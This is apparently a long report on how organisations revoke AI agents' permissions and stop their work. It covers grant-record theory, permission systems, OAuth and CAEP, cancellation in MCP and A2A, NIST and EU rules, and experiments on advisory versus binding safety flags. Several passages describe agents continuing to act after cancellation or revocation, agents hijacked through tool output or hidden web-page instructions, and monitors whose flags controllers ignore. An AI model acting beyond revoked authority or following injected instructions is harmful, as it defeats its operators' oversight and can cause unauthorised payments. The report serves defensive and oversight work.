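Two histories have the same state if the same futures are valid after both. A system that always decides correctly must distinguish histories with different states, but it can discard all other information about them.

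Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the number of such states. Let N be the number of people and agents other than the root, with N at least 2. For a single permission, there are histories that agree completely on who can reach whom but have at least

2^(N(N−1)/2)

different residual states. This holds whether the system deletes grants that have lost their source or keeps them in case the source returns.

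With three agents, the proof begins with the chain company → agent 1 → agent 2 → agent 3. Three shortcuts are possible: company → agent 2, company → agent 3, and agent 1 → agent 3. Adding any of them changes nothing about who can reach whom, because the chain already connects everyone in that order. Each shortcut can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of grants. A suitable series of revocations reveals whether each shortcut exists:

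| Shortcut | Revoke these grants | Then test |
|---|---|---|
| Company → agent 2 | Agent 1 → agent 2 | Can agent 2 still act? |
| Company → agent 3 | Agent 1 → agent 3 and agent 2 → agent 3 | Can agent 3 still act? |
| Agent 1 → agent 3 | Company → agent 3 and agent 2 → agent 3 | Can agent 3 still act? |

In each row, the answer is yes only if the shortcut exists, because revoking a grant that was never there has no effect. Any two of the eight sets differ in at least one shortcut, so their answers differ on at least one test. A system that kept only the table of who can reach whom would produce the same answers for all eight sets, so it would get some of these tests wrong.

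Choi and colleagues also calculate how much memory an exact system needs. If nobody can revoke anything, the system only has to store who has permission, so memory grows in proportion to the number of people and agents. With revocation, memory grows with the square of that number, since the system may need one bit for every possible grant from one of them to another. Deleting grants that have lost their source saves almost no memory in the worst case.

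Limiting the number of grantors saves more memory. If each holder can have only one grantor, the memory needed grows only slightly faster than the number of holders. For 100 people and agents and one permission, the three rules require roughly 100, 10,000 and 660 bits. But under the one-grantor rule, the payment agent in the diamond could never have a second source of authority to fall back on.

Even 10,000 bits is little more than a kilobyte, so a company can easily store the whole grant record. But it has to record the grants as they happen, because it can't reconstruct them from a list of current permissions.

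A system that keeps only part of the record must make some errors. Choi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average error rate when the shortcuts are random and a question about one of them is chosen after the system has stored its information. A system that has kept half the relevant bits will answer wrongly at least 11% of the time on average, and for one that has kept none, the bound is 50%. Further computation on the stored information cannot reduce the error below this bound, but rereading the original record can.

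### How language models performed on the same problem

To test language models, Choi and colleagues built pairs of invented histories. The two histories in a pair had the same current permissions and ended with the same revocation and question, but their correct answers were opposite. A model got a pair right only if it answered both questions correctly. A model that always answered "allow" would get half the individual answers right but no pairs, while one that guessed would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

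OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when it read the full history, but none when it read a summary of at most 256 tokens (here, fragments of words). A fixed program extracted the summaries, and in every pair it produced the same summary for both histories.

The score of zero reflects missing information. The summary omitted the grant that decided the question, so longer reasoning could not have helped. The two inputs in each pair were identical but had opposite correct answers, so a model that gave both the same answer was certain to get one right and one wrong. GPT-5.6 got exactly 32 of its 64 individual answers right. Because this design made a score near zero almost inevitable, the score of 30 out of 32 is more informative. It shows that the model could usually work out the answer from the complete record.

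Four smaller open-weight models also did badly with summaries, getting at most 2 of 16 pairs right. When a trusted system supplied the correct decision alongside the summary, they got 15 or 16 right. They got none right with a placebo that looked like the trusted decision but contained no information about the grants. This shows that models can pass on a correct decision, which is much easier than reaching one.

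Another test separated storing the information from using it. Two of the smaller models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, read a history in eight parts and updated a written memory after each part. The memory was limited to 1,024 tokens, which was enough for the complete grant record in every case.

| What the model had when it answered | Qwen3.6, pairs right of 96 | Gemma 4, pairs right of 96 |
|---|---|---|
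| Exact grant record | 94 | 88 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| Its own memory | 57 | 61 |

These errors had more than one cause. Qwen3.6 often wrote memories that gave the wrong result when a program applied the rules to them. In the histories with expiring grants, Gemma 4's memories gave the right result in 30 of 32 pairs, but the model answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. An agent that summarises its own conversation to save space faces both problems, so a company shouldn't keep its only grant record in one.

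Choi and colleagues then compared advice with enforcement, using 128 episodes of Qwen3.6 for each. The model attempted eight unauthorised actions under each arrangement. All eight took effect when the checks were advisory, and none did when a hard gate checked the trusted record before carrying out an action. Eight is a small number, and the result follows almost directly from how the two arrangements work. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the gate stopped the actions without improving the model's judgement, since the model got no complete pairs right in either run.

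All of these histories were artificial, and the gate always had the current record. Choi and colleagues did not test what happens when the gate's copy of the record is out of date.

### The new enemy problem

Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019) call that danger the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar*, a paper on the system that Google uses to check permissions for services such as Drive and YouTube. The problem has two forms.

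The first comes from applying changes in the wrong order. Alice removes Bob's access to a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it, where they inherit the folder's access list. If a server processes the move before the removal, Bob can read the new documents.

The second form comes from checking new content against an old access list. Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, and Charlie then adds new text. A server that has the new text but an old copy of the list shows the text to Bob. In both forms, Bob gets material that didn't exist, or wasn't in the folder, when he still had access.

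Zanzibar stores its data in a database whose timestamps follow the real order of changes, even between data centres. When someone changes a document, the service gets a marker containing a timestamp and saves it with the new version. Any later permission check for that version must use access data at least as recent as the marker. Most checks can still use a nearby copy that is a few seconds old, which keeps them fast.

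Suppose finance staff at the invented company upload a file of new bank details at 10:02, two minutes after the analyst rates the purchasing agent high-risk. A gate with a copy of the risk register from 09:58 would let the agent read the file. If the file carried a marker from 10:02, the gate would have to fetch a newer copy of the register first and would then refuse access.

The marker protects only new versions. The agent could still read yesterday's price list until the gate's copy was updated. A payment doesn't involve a new version of anything, so for payments the gate needs the current risk status at the commit point.

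Google can order changes in this way because it runs all the servers involved. The invented company doesn't share a clock with its bank and suppliers, and they may already have some of the agent's work by the time the company revokes a permission.

### Proving that delegated authority has ended

Zhu and Wang describe a task that could still make a purchase after its controller had cancelled it, revoked its token and seen its process exit. None of these observations proves that the task's authority has ended. A successful cancellation proves that a service accepted a request to stop. The main protocols for connecting agents don't treat it as a guarantee that the work has stopped, and experiments on stop controls in agent frameworks have found tasks that continued after cancellation. OAuth revocation covers the named token, but other credentials derived from it may still work. The exit of a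 process proves only that one process has ended.

Even if every service reports that it has nothing left to do, work may remain in a message travelling between two of them. The first service can correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends the message, and the second can correctly report an empty incoming queue just before it receives it.

Zhu and Wang define a stronger condition, root-scoped quiescence. It holds when authority from one source can no longer cause new protected actions, such as payments, and the company has accounted for every action that got through during the shutdown. Work that depends on a different source may continue.

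The company's central record gives each source of authority a version number. The protocol begins with a "cut", which permanently retires the current version. After that, nobody can issue or extend a permission under the old version. The cut also freezes the lists of services the old authority could reach and messages already sent under it.

The cut alone doesn't stop work that is already under way. Each service must also install a fence, a rule at its own commit point that refuses any action under the retired version. The service uses its own log to decide whether an action came before or after its fence, so nobody has to compare clocks between companies. Suppose that the invented company retires version 7 of the manager's authority:

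| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The company makes the cut | Nobody can issue new permissions under version 7 |
| 10:01 | The payment service receives a payment under version 7 | The payment goes through, and the service must later issue a receipt for it |
| 10:02 | The payment service installs its fence | The service refuses later actions under version 7 |
| 10:03 | Another payment arrives under version 7 | The service refuses it |

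Every message between services has a unique identifier. For each message on the list, the company needs a record that the receiving service turned it into a tracked task, refused it at the fence, or let it expire. Matching identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate could leave the totals equal.

A verifier then gives one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent: the evidence is complete, and the old authority cannot cause any further protected action.
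- Not-Quiescent: there is evidence of something still open, such as an unfinished task or an undelivered message.
- Indeterminate: nothing is known to be open, but some of the evidence is missing or contradictory.

Waiting never turns either of the last two into the first.

The protocol also covers a case that VERA does not. Suppose the stock agent's authority comes from the finance director and the purchasing agent's from the manager. After the manager's authority ends, VERA correctly leaves the payment agent with its permission, but it doesn't determine what happens to jobs the purchasing agent has already given it. Zhu and Wang's protocol records which authority each job is using. A job under the manager's authority can continue only if the company makes a new decision to authorise it under the director's, and the switch must happen in a single step. Otherwise, the purchasing agent's jobs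 could continue just because the payment agent also works for someone else.

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a worker process had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The action went through in both cases that used only cancellation and in the one case that used a cut without a fence. The system blocked it in both cases that used a cut and a fence. It also blocked the action after a restart, and when a second process tried to use a copy of the record from before the cut.

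All 17 cases ended as the authors had specified, and a separately written checker confirmed every result. The checker also rejected 44 records that the authors had altered to conceal errors. But the tests ran on local files without a network, and the "effects" were log entries. The tests show that the program follows the protocol in these cases, but not whether real banks, suppliers or agent platforms could provide the evidence it needs.

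The proof that a Quiescent verdict is never false assumes that every route to a protected action passes through a service on the company's list, that those services report truthfully, and that each task records which authority it uses. If an engineer has pasted a payment key into a script that nobody listed, the proof no longer applies, and the verdict could be wrong. Even a correct verdict doesn't undo actions already taken, so the payment at 10:01 stands unless someone arranges a refund.

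Some services can't meet the conditions. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service offers neither a complete list of its open work nor a fence, no method can always tell whether the old authority has ended, because a service with a pending order may look exactly like one without. A supplier that takes orders by e-mail probably offers neither. The verdict would stay Indeterminate until the supplier had confirmed what happened to each order and agreed to refuse new ones.

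## What written rules and protocols require

A written rule can make a company act on a risk flag only if it specifies what the company must do, by when, and who is responsible. Most of the rules and protocols below leave at least one of these unspecified. Several let the company choose its own deadline, and the main technical standard for sending risk ratings leaves the response entirely to the receiver.

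### High-risk people, leavers and movers

US federal agencies choose their security controls from a catalogue that NIST publishes as SP 800-53. NIST groups many of these controls into low, moderate and high baselines, depending on how much harm a system failure could cause. Many controls contain blanks that each organisation fills in with its own deadline or definition.

AC-2(13) links risk to access more directly than any other control. STIG Viewer's *Disable Accounts for High-risk Individuals* gives its text and lists it in the moderate and high baselines. The control requires an organisation to disable an individual's accounts within a set period after discovering a significant risk. The organisation sets the period and defines which risks are significant. NIST's discussion covers people who, on reliable evidence, intend to misuse their access, and people "through whom adversaries will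 cause harm". NIST expects system administrators, lawyers, personnel managers and senior officials to coordinate closely.

AC-2(13) requires an organisation to remove access when it discovers a significant risk, but a new rating in a risk register may not count as such a discovery. An organisation that defines "significant risks" narrowly can rate someone as high risk without triggering the control. It can prevent this by including "a rating of high in the risk register" in its definition.

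When someone leaves, myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination* gives the organisation five duties, two of which remove the person's access. The organisation must disable their system access within a period it chooses and revoke their credentials, for which the control sets no separate deadline. The control doesn't mention permissions the person passed on to others. If the procurement manager leaves, her purchasing agent may hold a key in its own name, and it's unclear whether that key counts as a credential "associated with the individual".

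The rule for people who change jobs within an organisation is looser. *PS-5 Personnel Transfer*, from myctrl.tools, requires the organisation to review whether the person still needs their access, start its transfer procedure within a period it chooses, and modify the access as needed. The deadline applies to starting the procedure, so the person may still have the old access after the deadline.

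Some controls accept a warning in place of removal. The main account-management control, AC-2, requires the organisation to notify account managers when someone leaves, moves or no longer needs certain information. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security* includes an optional addition to PS-4 that lets the organisation choose software to notify staff of a termination, disable access, or both. A company can meet that control by automating only the notification.

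AC-3(8) fits a change of risk status better than any of these. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(8) Revocation Of Access Authorizations* describes a duty to enforce revocations that result from changes to a subject's security attributes, and a risk rating can be such an attribute. The subject can be a process acting for a user, which fits the purchasing agent well. But the organisation writes its own timing rules. Under NIST's guidance, someone removed from a group may keep access until she next opens the file, while changes to security labels may take effect immediately. Either outcome for the file reader P, 200 further records or none, could therefore comply.

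NIST also leaves AC-3(8) out of all three baselines, so an organisation has to choose to add it. The US military has a stricter requirement for voice and video systems, which must immediately enforce any change to a user's privileges (STIG Viewer, 2020).

### The one-hour limit

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, fills in some of NIST's blanks. Cloudaware's *AC-2(13) Disable Accounts for High-risk Individuals*, a software vendor's copy of the FedRAMP controls, gives a limit of one hour to disable an account after the risk is discovered. The cloud provider still defines which risks count. A second version of myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, for cloud services that the US military uses, also lists one hour as FedRAMP's limit for disabling leavers' access.

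An hour is a tight deadline if a lawyer and a personnel manager have to agree before anyone disables an account, but it's a long time for software. If the purchasing agent were subject to this limit and the hour began at 10:00, it could make 1,200 calls before the deadline.

Disabling the account may not end access either. Suppose the agent renews its one-hour token at 10:58 and the company disables its account at 10:59. The company has met the deadline, but the token works until 11:58, by which time the agent has made 2,360 calls since the flag. AC-2(13) doesn't mention tokens or sessions, so the company could reasonably claim that it had complied.

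### Whether the NIST controls cover AI agents

AC-2 lists service accounts, which AI agents normally have, among the types of account that an organisation may manage. But the duty in AC-2(13) to act on a high risk applies to "individuals", meaning people.

A company can get most of the same effect from a related control. CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts* covers any account that has expired, no longer has a user, has been inactive for too long or violates the organisation's policy. If the company's policy barred agents rated high-risk from having active accounts, an agent's account would violate it as soon as the rating changed to high, and the time allowed for disabling the account would start to run. The organisation again sets that time limit. TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management*, the rule at a Texas university, allows 24 hours, in which the purchasing agent could make 28,800 calls.

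NIST has begun work on agents but hasn't extended AC-2(13) to them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether access policies can change when an agent gains new tools. Their paper is a request for comments on a possible demonstration project, so it sets no requirements, and it doesn't mention AC-2(13). They suggest that SCIM, an existing standard for managing accounts across several systems, could help revoke agent identities. The first project would exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, probably the ones a company would most want to cut off quickly. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

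A second NIST project will adapt the existing controls to AI systems. NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project's page lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses, but the only draft overlay it offers is an outline for predictive AI. For now, a federal agency that wants a deadline for high-risk agents has to write its own.

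### What CISA, NSA and their partners advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends "trigger-action protocols" that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two US agencies, CISA and NSA, and the national cyber-security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Of these texts, it most clearly recommends that a change in an agent's risk should reduce its access without waiting for a person to act.

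The agencies also explain why a single check at start-up is unsafe. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, e-mail and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. In another scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions after an attacker compromises one of its components.

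To prevent this, the agencies recommend that a central decision point verify identity and permission for each request, and that agents provide fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. They also want companies to deny access to any agent missing from a trusted registry, prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and give every delegation an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Choi and colleagues' proof supports keeping that record, since a company can't work out the correct result of a revocation without it.

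Other items on the list are weaker. The agencies suggest that monitoring should trigger "alerts or pauses", but an alert alone doesn't stop an agent. They recommend lowering an agent's trust score after unusual behaviour but don't specify how its permissions should change as a result. They also advise configuring agents to stop and ask a person when uncertain. This helps with honest mistakes, but an agent following an attacker's instructions may not stop.

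None of the recommendations has a deadline, and nobody enforces them. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in a shorter notice, which lists mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents "where necessary". The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that pays invoices.

### Revoking an OAuth token

OAuth's revocation procedure, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009), dates from 2013 and works as follows:

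1. The client, the software that holds the token, sends the token to the authorisation server and proves its own identity.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to that client.
3. The server invalidates the token and reports success.

The client makes the request to revoke a token. This works when a user logs out or uninstalls an app, but not when the client is the purchasing agent and an attacker controls it. The analyst would then have to revoke the token through the server's own administrative tools, which the standard doesn't define.

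The standard is also less strict about access tokens, which matter most. It requires servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens, the long-lived credentials that a client exchanges for new access tokens, but only recommends this for access tokens. A server can therefore follow the standard and block every future renewal while the current access token keeps working. The server also reports success when a client sends a token that was already invalid, so an engineer who submits the wrong string may think she has revoked a token.

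Whether revocation has any effect on an access token depends on how the service checks it. Some tokens are random strings that the service has to look up. Others are self-contained. They list the holder, the permitted actions and the expiry time, and the authorisation server signs that list. The service checks the signature with the authorisation server's public key and the expiry time against its own clock. Revocation changes a record at the authorisation server but not the token, the key or the clock, so the service accepts the token until it expires.

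RFC 7009 says that to revoke self-contained tokens immediately, a company's authorisation server has to communicate with the services that accept them, but the standard doesn't define how. It describes short-lived tokens as an alternative.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662), from 2015, lets a service check whether a token is still active. The service sends the token to the authorisation server, which returns a field called "active", set to true or false. The server must return false for a revoked token. The service may store the reply to save time, but it then won't detect a revocation until it checks again.

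Introspection shows whether a token is active, not whether the agent's risk status has changed. Even if the invented company's payment service checked the token on every call, the token would remain active until the risk register notified the token service at 10:05 and the token service revoked it. The agent could make 100 calls in the five minutes before then. If the two systems weren't connected, introspection would keep returning "true" until the token expired.

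### Sending a risk rating to other systems

If a user is fired forty minutes into the life of a one-hour token, a service that doesn't check the token through introspection will accept it for another twenty minutes. API Evangelist, which gives this example, claims that OAuth has no mechanism for informing the service, but this overlooks introspection. The Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify another of such changes. The OpenID Foundation approved it in September 2025, together with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the events to send. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* calls them part of the first global standards for this purpose.

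One system, the transmitter, sends events to another, the receiver. Tulshibagwale (2025) explains in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* that the two first agree on which events to exchange, about whom, and how to deliver them. When something changes, the transmitter creates a security event token, a signed message describing the change. It either pushes the message to the receiver or waits for the receiver to collect it. The receiver checks that the message is valid, acknowledges it and decides what to do.

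A receiver's acknowledgement confirms only that a message was delivered. For pushed events, an IETF standard (RFC 8935) advises receivers to acknowledge a message before any lengthy processing. The risk register therefore can't treat an acknowledgement as proof that access has ended. A Flask security server, by contrast, could treat its object managers' confirmations as proof.

CAEP does define an event for a change in risk. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, call it risk-level-change. The invented company could send this one to its payment service, with times that the real message would write as seconds since 1970:

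| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Risk register | Identifies the transmitter |
| aud | Payment service | Identifies the intended receiver |
| jti | A unique code | Distinguishes this message from others |
| iat | 10:05:00 | Time of the message |
| sub_id | Purchasing agent's account | Identifies whose risk changed |
| event type | risk-level-change | Identifies the kind of event |
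| event_timestamp | 10:00:00 | Time of the change (optional) |
| principal | USER | Kind of subject (required) |
| current_level | HIGH | New level: LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH (required) |
| previous_level | LOW | Old level (optional) |
| risk_reason | UNUSUAL_ORDERS | Reason for the change (recommended) |

The listed subject types include users, devices, sessions and groups, but not AI agents. The example treats the agent as a user, which seems acceptable because CAEP covers "human or robotic users".

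The two times let the receiver calculate how late the message is. In CAEP's sample the gap is 168 seconds, enough for the purchasing agent to make 56 calls. The sample also appears to contain a mistake, since it gives a password found in a data breach as the reason the risk fell from high to low. A receiver should act on the level and treat the reason as background.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), by Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, describes events that receivers can use to reduce access, but it doesn't require a receiver to act on a change in risk level. Its only requirement for a receiver of a risk-level-change event is that, if the old level is missing, the receiver must assume the transmitter doesn't know it. A payment service could therefore store a new risk level of "HIGH", pay the next invoice and still conform to CAEP.

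This is a sensible choice for a standard that connects separate companies. A bank may not want a customer's software to decide when the bank closes a session, and the same rating might justify blocking a payment but not a price lookup. Risk-level-change is therefore a flag, and to make it part of a gate, the two companies need their own rule, such as "on HIGH, refuse payments and end open sessions within ten seconds".

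CAEP also has a session-revoked event, which reports that a session has ended. This event is less open to interpretation than a risk level, although CAEP sets no deadline for the receiver to close its own session.

### Cancelling a task

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Both let a client ask for a task to stop, but the side receiving the request decides whether the task can be stopped.

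In the November 2025 version of MCP, the client asks the tool server to cancel a request by sending a notice that identifies it. The server should then stop working on the request, but it may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished or can't cancel the work. The server doesn't reply to the notice, so the client doesn't learn whether the work stopped. The client can't rely on cutting the connection either, because the server should not treat a lost connection as a cancellation.

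That version also includes an experimental feature for long-running tasks, in which a cancellation request does get a reply. The server should try to stop the task and must mark it "cancelled" before replying. The task keeps that label even if the work continues and finishes. An order placed through such a tool could appear as cancelled in the company's records and still reach the supplier.

A2A works similarly. The receiving agent tries to cancel the task, but the protocol doesn't guarantee success. The agent can return an error if the task can no longer be cancelled.

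Cancellation has to be cooperative because the two programs may run on different companies' computers. The client can send a message, but it doesn't control the other company's processes, credentials or queues. Some work also has no safe stopping point. If a tool has debited one account but not yet credited another, finishing may be better than stopping.

### When a regulator finds an AI system risky or misclassified

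The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their uses. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is normally high-risk, and its provider must meet requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. A provider can claim an exemption if the software performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date.

Article 80 applies when a national authority suspects that a provider has wrongly claimed its system is not high-risk. The authority evaluates the system and, if it finds that it is high-risk, must require the provider to comply without undue delay. It may set a deadline for corrective action. The new classification doesn't switch the system off, so employers may continue to use it in the meantime. If the provider fails to comply, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to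 avoid the rules.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a market surveillance authority finds that such a system breaks the Act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if other EU product law sets a shorter period. If the operator doesn't act, the authority must take provisional measures itself.

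Withdrawing a system prevents further supply but leaves existing access in place, much like refusing to renew a token. A recall can also include disabling the copies that customers already use.

Article 26 puts a more direct duty on organisations that use high-risk systems. If an organisation has reason to think that its system presents such a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authority. The organisation makes this judgement itself, without waiting for the authority to finish its evaluation.

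Articles 79 and 80 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but most of the high-risk duties did not. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, authorities have little to enforce under Article 80, and the duty to suspend under Article 26 does not apply. Authorities can still use Article 79 against systems that break rules already in force, such as the Act's bans on certain practices.

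### Orders that bind the company after revocation

*Law at the Speed of AI* explains that a company can remain bound by an agent's orders until the supplier has notice that the agent's authority has been revoked. In the English case *Summers v Solomon* (1857), the manager of Solomon's jewellery shop regularly ordered jewellery from Summers, and Solomon paid for it. After leaving the job, the manager ordered more jewellery in Solomon's name and disappeared with it. Solomon had to pay because his earlier payments had led Summers to believe that the manager could order on his behalf, and nobody had told Summers that this had changed.

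The general rule is apparent authority, also called ostensible authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has apparent authority when the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal did or said. Apparent authority lasts until that belief is no longer reasonable.

This rule concerns human agents, and the *Restatement* doesn't treat a computer program as a legal agent. A court might instead treat the purchasing agent as the company's tool and attribute its orders directly to the company. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) allows automated systems to form contracts that no person has reviewed. Either approach could leave the company liable for the 10:30 order if the supplier had no reason to doubt it. A supplier that planted the hidden instructions would have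 a much weaker claim because it did not deal in good faith.

The company should therefore notify its suppliers when it revokes the agent's authority. It could send the notice automatically when the risk status changes, but each supplier still has to read it and connect it to the agent's orders. A contract can make this more reliable by specifying where to send notices and how soon they take effect.

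### The texts compared

| Text | Trigger | What must happen | Deadline | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2(13) | Discovery of a significant risk from an individual | Disable accounts | Organisation chooses; FedRAMP: one hour | Organisation or cloud provider |
| AC-2(3) | Account expires, loses its user, is inactive or violates policy | Disable account | Organisation chooses | Organisation |
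| AC-3(8) | Change to a security attribute | Enforce any resulting revocation | Organisation chooses | Organisation |
| PS-4 | Employment ends | Disable access and revoke credentials | Organisation chooses for access; FedRAMP: one hour | Organisation or cloud provider |
| PS-5 | Change of job | Review access and modify it as needed | Organisation chooses when to start | Organisation |
| Australian Signals Directorate guidance | Unexpected agent behaviour | Restrict permissions automatically (advice only) | None | Developer, vendor or operator |
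| OAuth revocation | Request from the client | Invalidate the token, if the server supports this for its type | Immediate, apart from propagation | Authorisation server |
| OAuth introspection | Query from a service | Report whether the token is active | At each query | Authorisation server replies; service refuses |
| CAEP risk-level-change | Transmitter reports a new risk level | Nothing | None | Receiver, if it chooses |
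| MCP and A2A cancellation | Request from the client | Try to stop the task | None | Tool server or receiving agent |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw or recall it | At most 15 working days | Operator, then the authority |
| AI Act, Article 80 | Authority finds that an exempted system is high-risk | Bring it into compliance | Authority may set one | Provider, then the authority |
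| AI Act, Article 26 | User has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk | Suspend use | Without undue delay, from December 2027 at the earliest | Organisation using the system |
| Apparent authority | Other party learns that authority has ended | Later orders no longer bind the company | On notice | Company notifies; courts decide disputes |

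## Experiments on warnings that an agent system records but does not act on

Under CAEP, a receiver may store a risk level of "HIGH" and carry on as before. Many agent programs treat their own safety warnings the same way. In a common design, a language model writes a plan, a reviewer (often the same model) criticises it, and a controller, which is ordinary program code, determines what happens next. If the reviewer flags the plan as unsafe, the controller may log the flag and continue.

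In the preprint *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Yuhang Wang of Fudan University gave agents office tasks such as handling e-mail and files, and planted a harmful step in each plan. Wang changed only what the controller did whenever the reviewer raised a flag, which was to log it in advisory runs and stop the task in binding runs. The attack succeeded in 48.3% of 203 advisory runs and 10.8% of 194 binding runs.

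These pooled figures include open-weight models, whose flags often failed to trigger a stop. For the five commercial models alone, success ranged from 26.4% to 58.0% with an advisory flag and from 0% to 2.0% with a binding one.

False alarms matter because a reviewer that flagged every plan would also reduce attack success to zero. When the flag was binding, the controller wrongly stopped 4 of 250 harmless tasks, or 1.6%. The plans for all four contained cautious wording, such as a reminder to verify the user's permission. Wang ran this check only on the commercial models.

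Two of the models under test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged whether each attack had succeeded. On a sample of 50 runs, their agreement score was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The binding results depend less on the judges, because every stopped run counted automatically as a failed attack. The paper also reports 48.3% for two samples of different sizes, 203 and 723 runs, which may be a mistake.

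The attacker in these tests could already alter the agent's plan, whereas the purchasing agent's attacker could only put text on a web page. When Wang delivered the harmful instruction through a tool's output, the attack succeeded in 1.8% of advisory runs on the same kind of task and in 12.3% on tasks from AgentDojo. The gap between 48.3% and 10.8% is therefore good evidence that making a flag binding matters, but a poor estimate of how often a real company's agent would come to harm.

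### Testing the formula

Wang separates two probabilities. The detection probability, p_d, is the chance that the reviewer flags a harmful plan. The enforcement probability, p_e, is the chance that the controller stops the task once there is a flag. The paper claims a lower bound:

attack success ≥ 1 − p_d × p_e

With an advisory flag, p_e is about 0, so nearly every attack should succeed, but fewer than half did. With a binding flag, p_e is 1, so the paper's estimate of 0.71 for p_d implies that at least 29% of attacks should succeed, but only 10.8% did. The paper nevertheless lists both results as confirmations.

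Wang explains the advisory result by saying that agents sometimes stop on their own, so p_e is small but not zero. But the formula gives 48.3% only if p_e is about 0.73 (0.517 ÷ 0.71).

The 29% floor is for one round of review, but the paper's proof covers several rounds, and an attack survives T of them with probability (1 − p_d × p_e)^T. With three independent rounds, the floor would be 0.29³, or about 2.4%, which is compatible with 10.8%.

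The formula also needs a base success rate, a, because an attack can fail even when nobody stops the task. The agent may drop the harmful step while revising its plan, for example. If p_d now means the chance of a flag at any point in the run, then

attack success = a × (1 − p_d × p_e)

The advisory runs give a = 0.483. For the binding runs, 0.108 = 0.483 × (1 − p_d × p_e), so p_d × p_e is about 0.78. This calculation assumes that advisory flags stopped no attacks, that both sets of runs had the same mix of models, tasks and attacks, and that the reviewer was as likely to flag attacks that would have failed anyway as attacks that would have succeeded.

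Since p_e cannot exceed 1, p_d must be at least 0.78, which is higher than the paper's 0.71. That difference could be chance, because the product could be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.85 after allowing for sampling error.

The same calculation works for Wang's larger tests, which used 11,414 runs on 200 tasks and 2,409 runs on AgentDojo:

| Test | Success, advisory | Success, binding | p_d × p_e |
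|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled set | 48.3% | 10.8% | 0.78 |
| 200 tasks, five models | 58.0% | 5.3% | 0.91 |
| 200 tasks, Grok-4.3 only | 62.2% | 31.7% | 0.49 |
| AgentDojo, three models | 56.2% | 15.4% | 0.73 |
| AgentDojo, Grok-4 only | 76.8% | 47.3% | 0.38 |
| AgentDojo, without Grok-4 | 47.3% | 2.5% | 0.95 |

Wang's main conclusion survives the correction. If p_e is 0, attack success equals a, however good the reviewer is.

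### Flags that the controller could not read

The two Grok results are much worse than the others because the controller usually found no flag to act on. 87% of Grok-4's binding runs on AgentDojo had no recorded stop signal, compared with 34% on Wang's own tasks. According to the paper, the flag was either missing or in a format that the program didn't recognise. The table therefore doesn't show how many of these runs were failures of detection (a missing flag) and how many were failures of enforcement (an unreadable one).

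In both cases the controller let the plan continue. A gate that required a readable "safe" verdict would have blocked it, just as a rule that requires a current low rating blocks an agent whose rating is missing. The gate would also have stopped harmless tasks whose reviews were unclear, but Wang didn't measure how many.

Wang instead trained a small model to interpret ambiguous reviews. Keyword rules let 15.0% of attacks through, the untrained model 2.63%, and the trained model 0.71%, so most of the improvement came from using a language model rather than from training it. The reviews were synthetic, and on one type of ambiguous review the trained model stopped every harmless task. If the model's answer was neither "halt" nor "continue", the program continued, a fallback that Wang calls conservative but that is permissive for a safety gate.

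Wang also inspected two agent frameworks, AutoGen 0.2.38 and LangChain 0.2.16, and found that neither stops an agent by default when a reviewer raises a safety flag, though developers can add this setting. In simulations of the frameworks, making the flag binding cut attack success from 74% to 24% in one and from 83% to 31% in the other. The paper's claim that p_e is about zero in every framework tested is based on simulations and old software versions, so it may not hold for current products.

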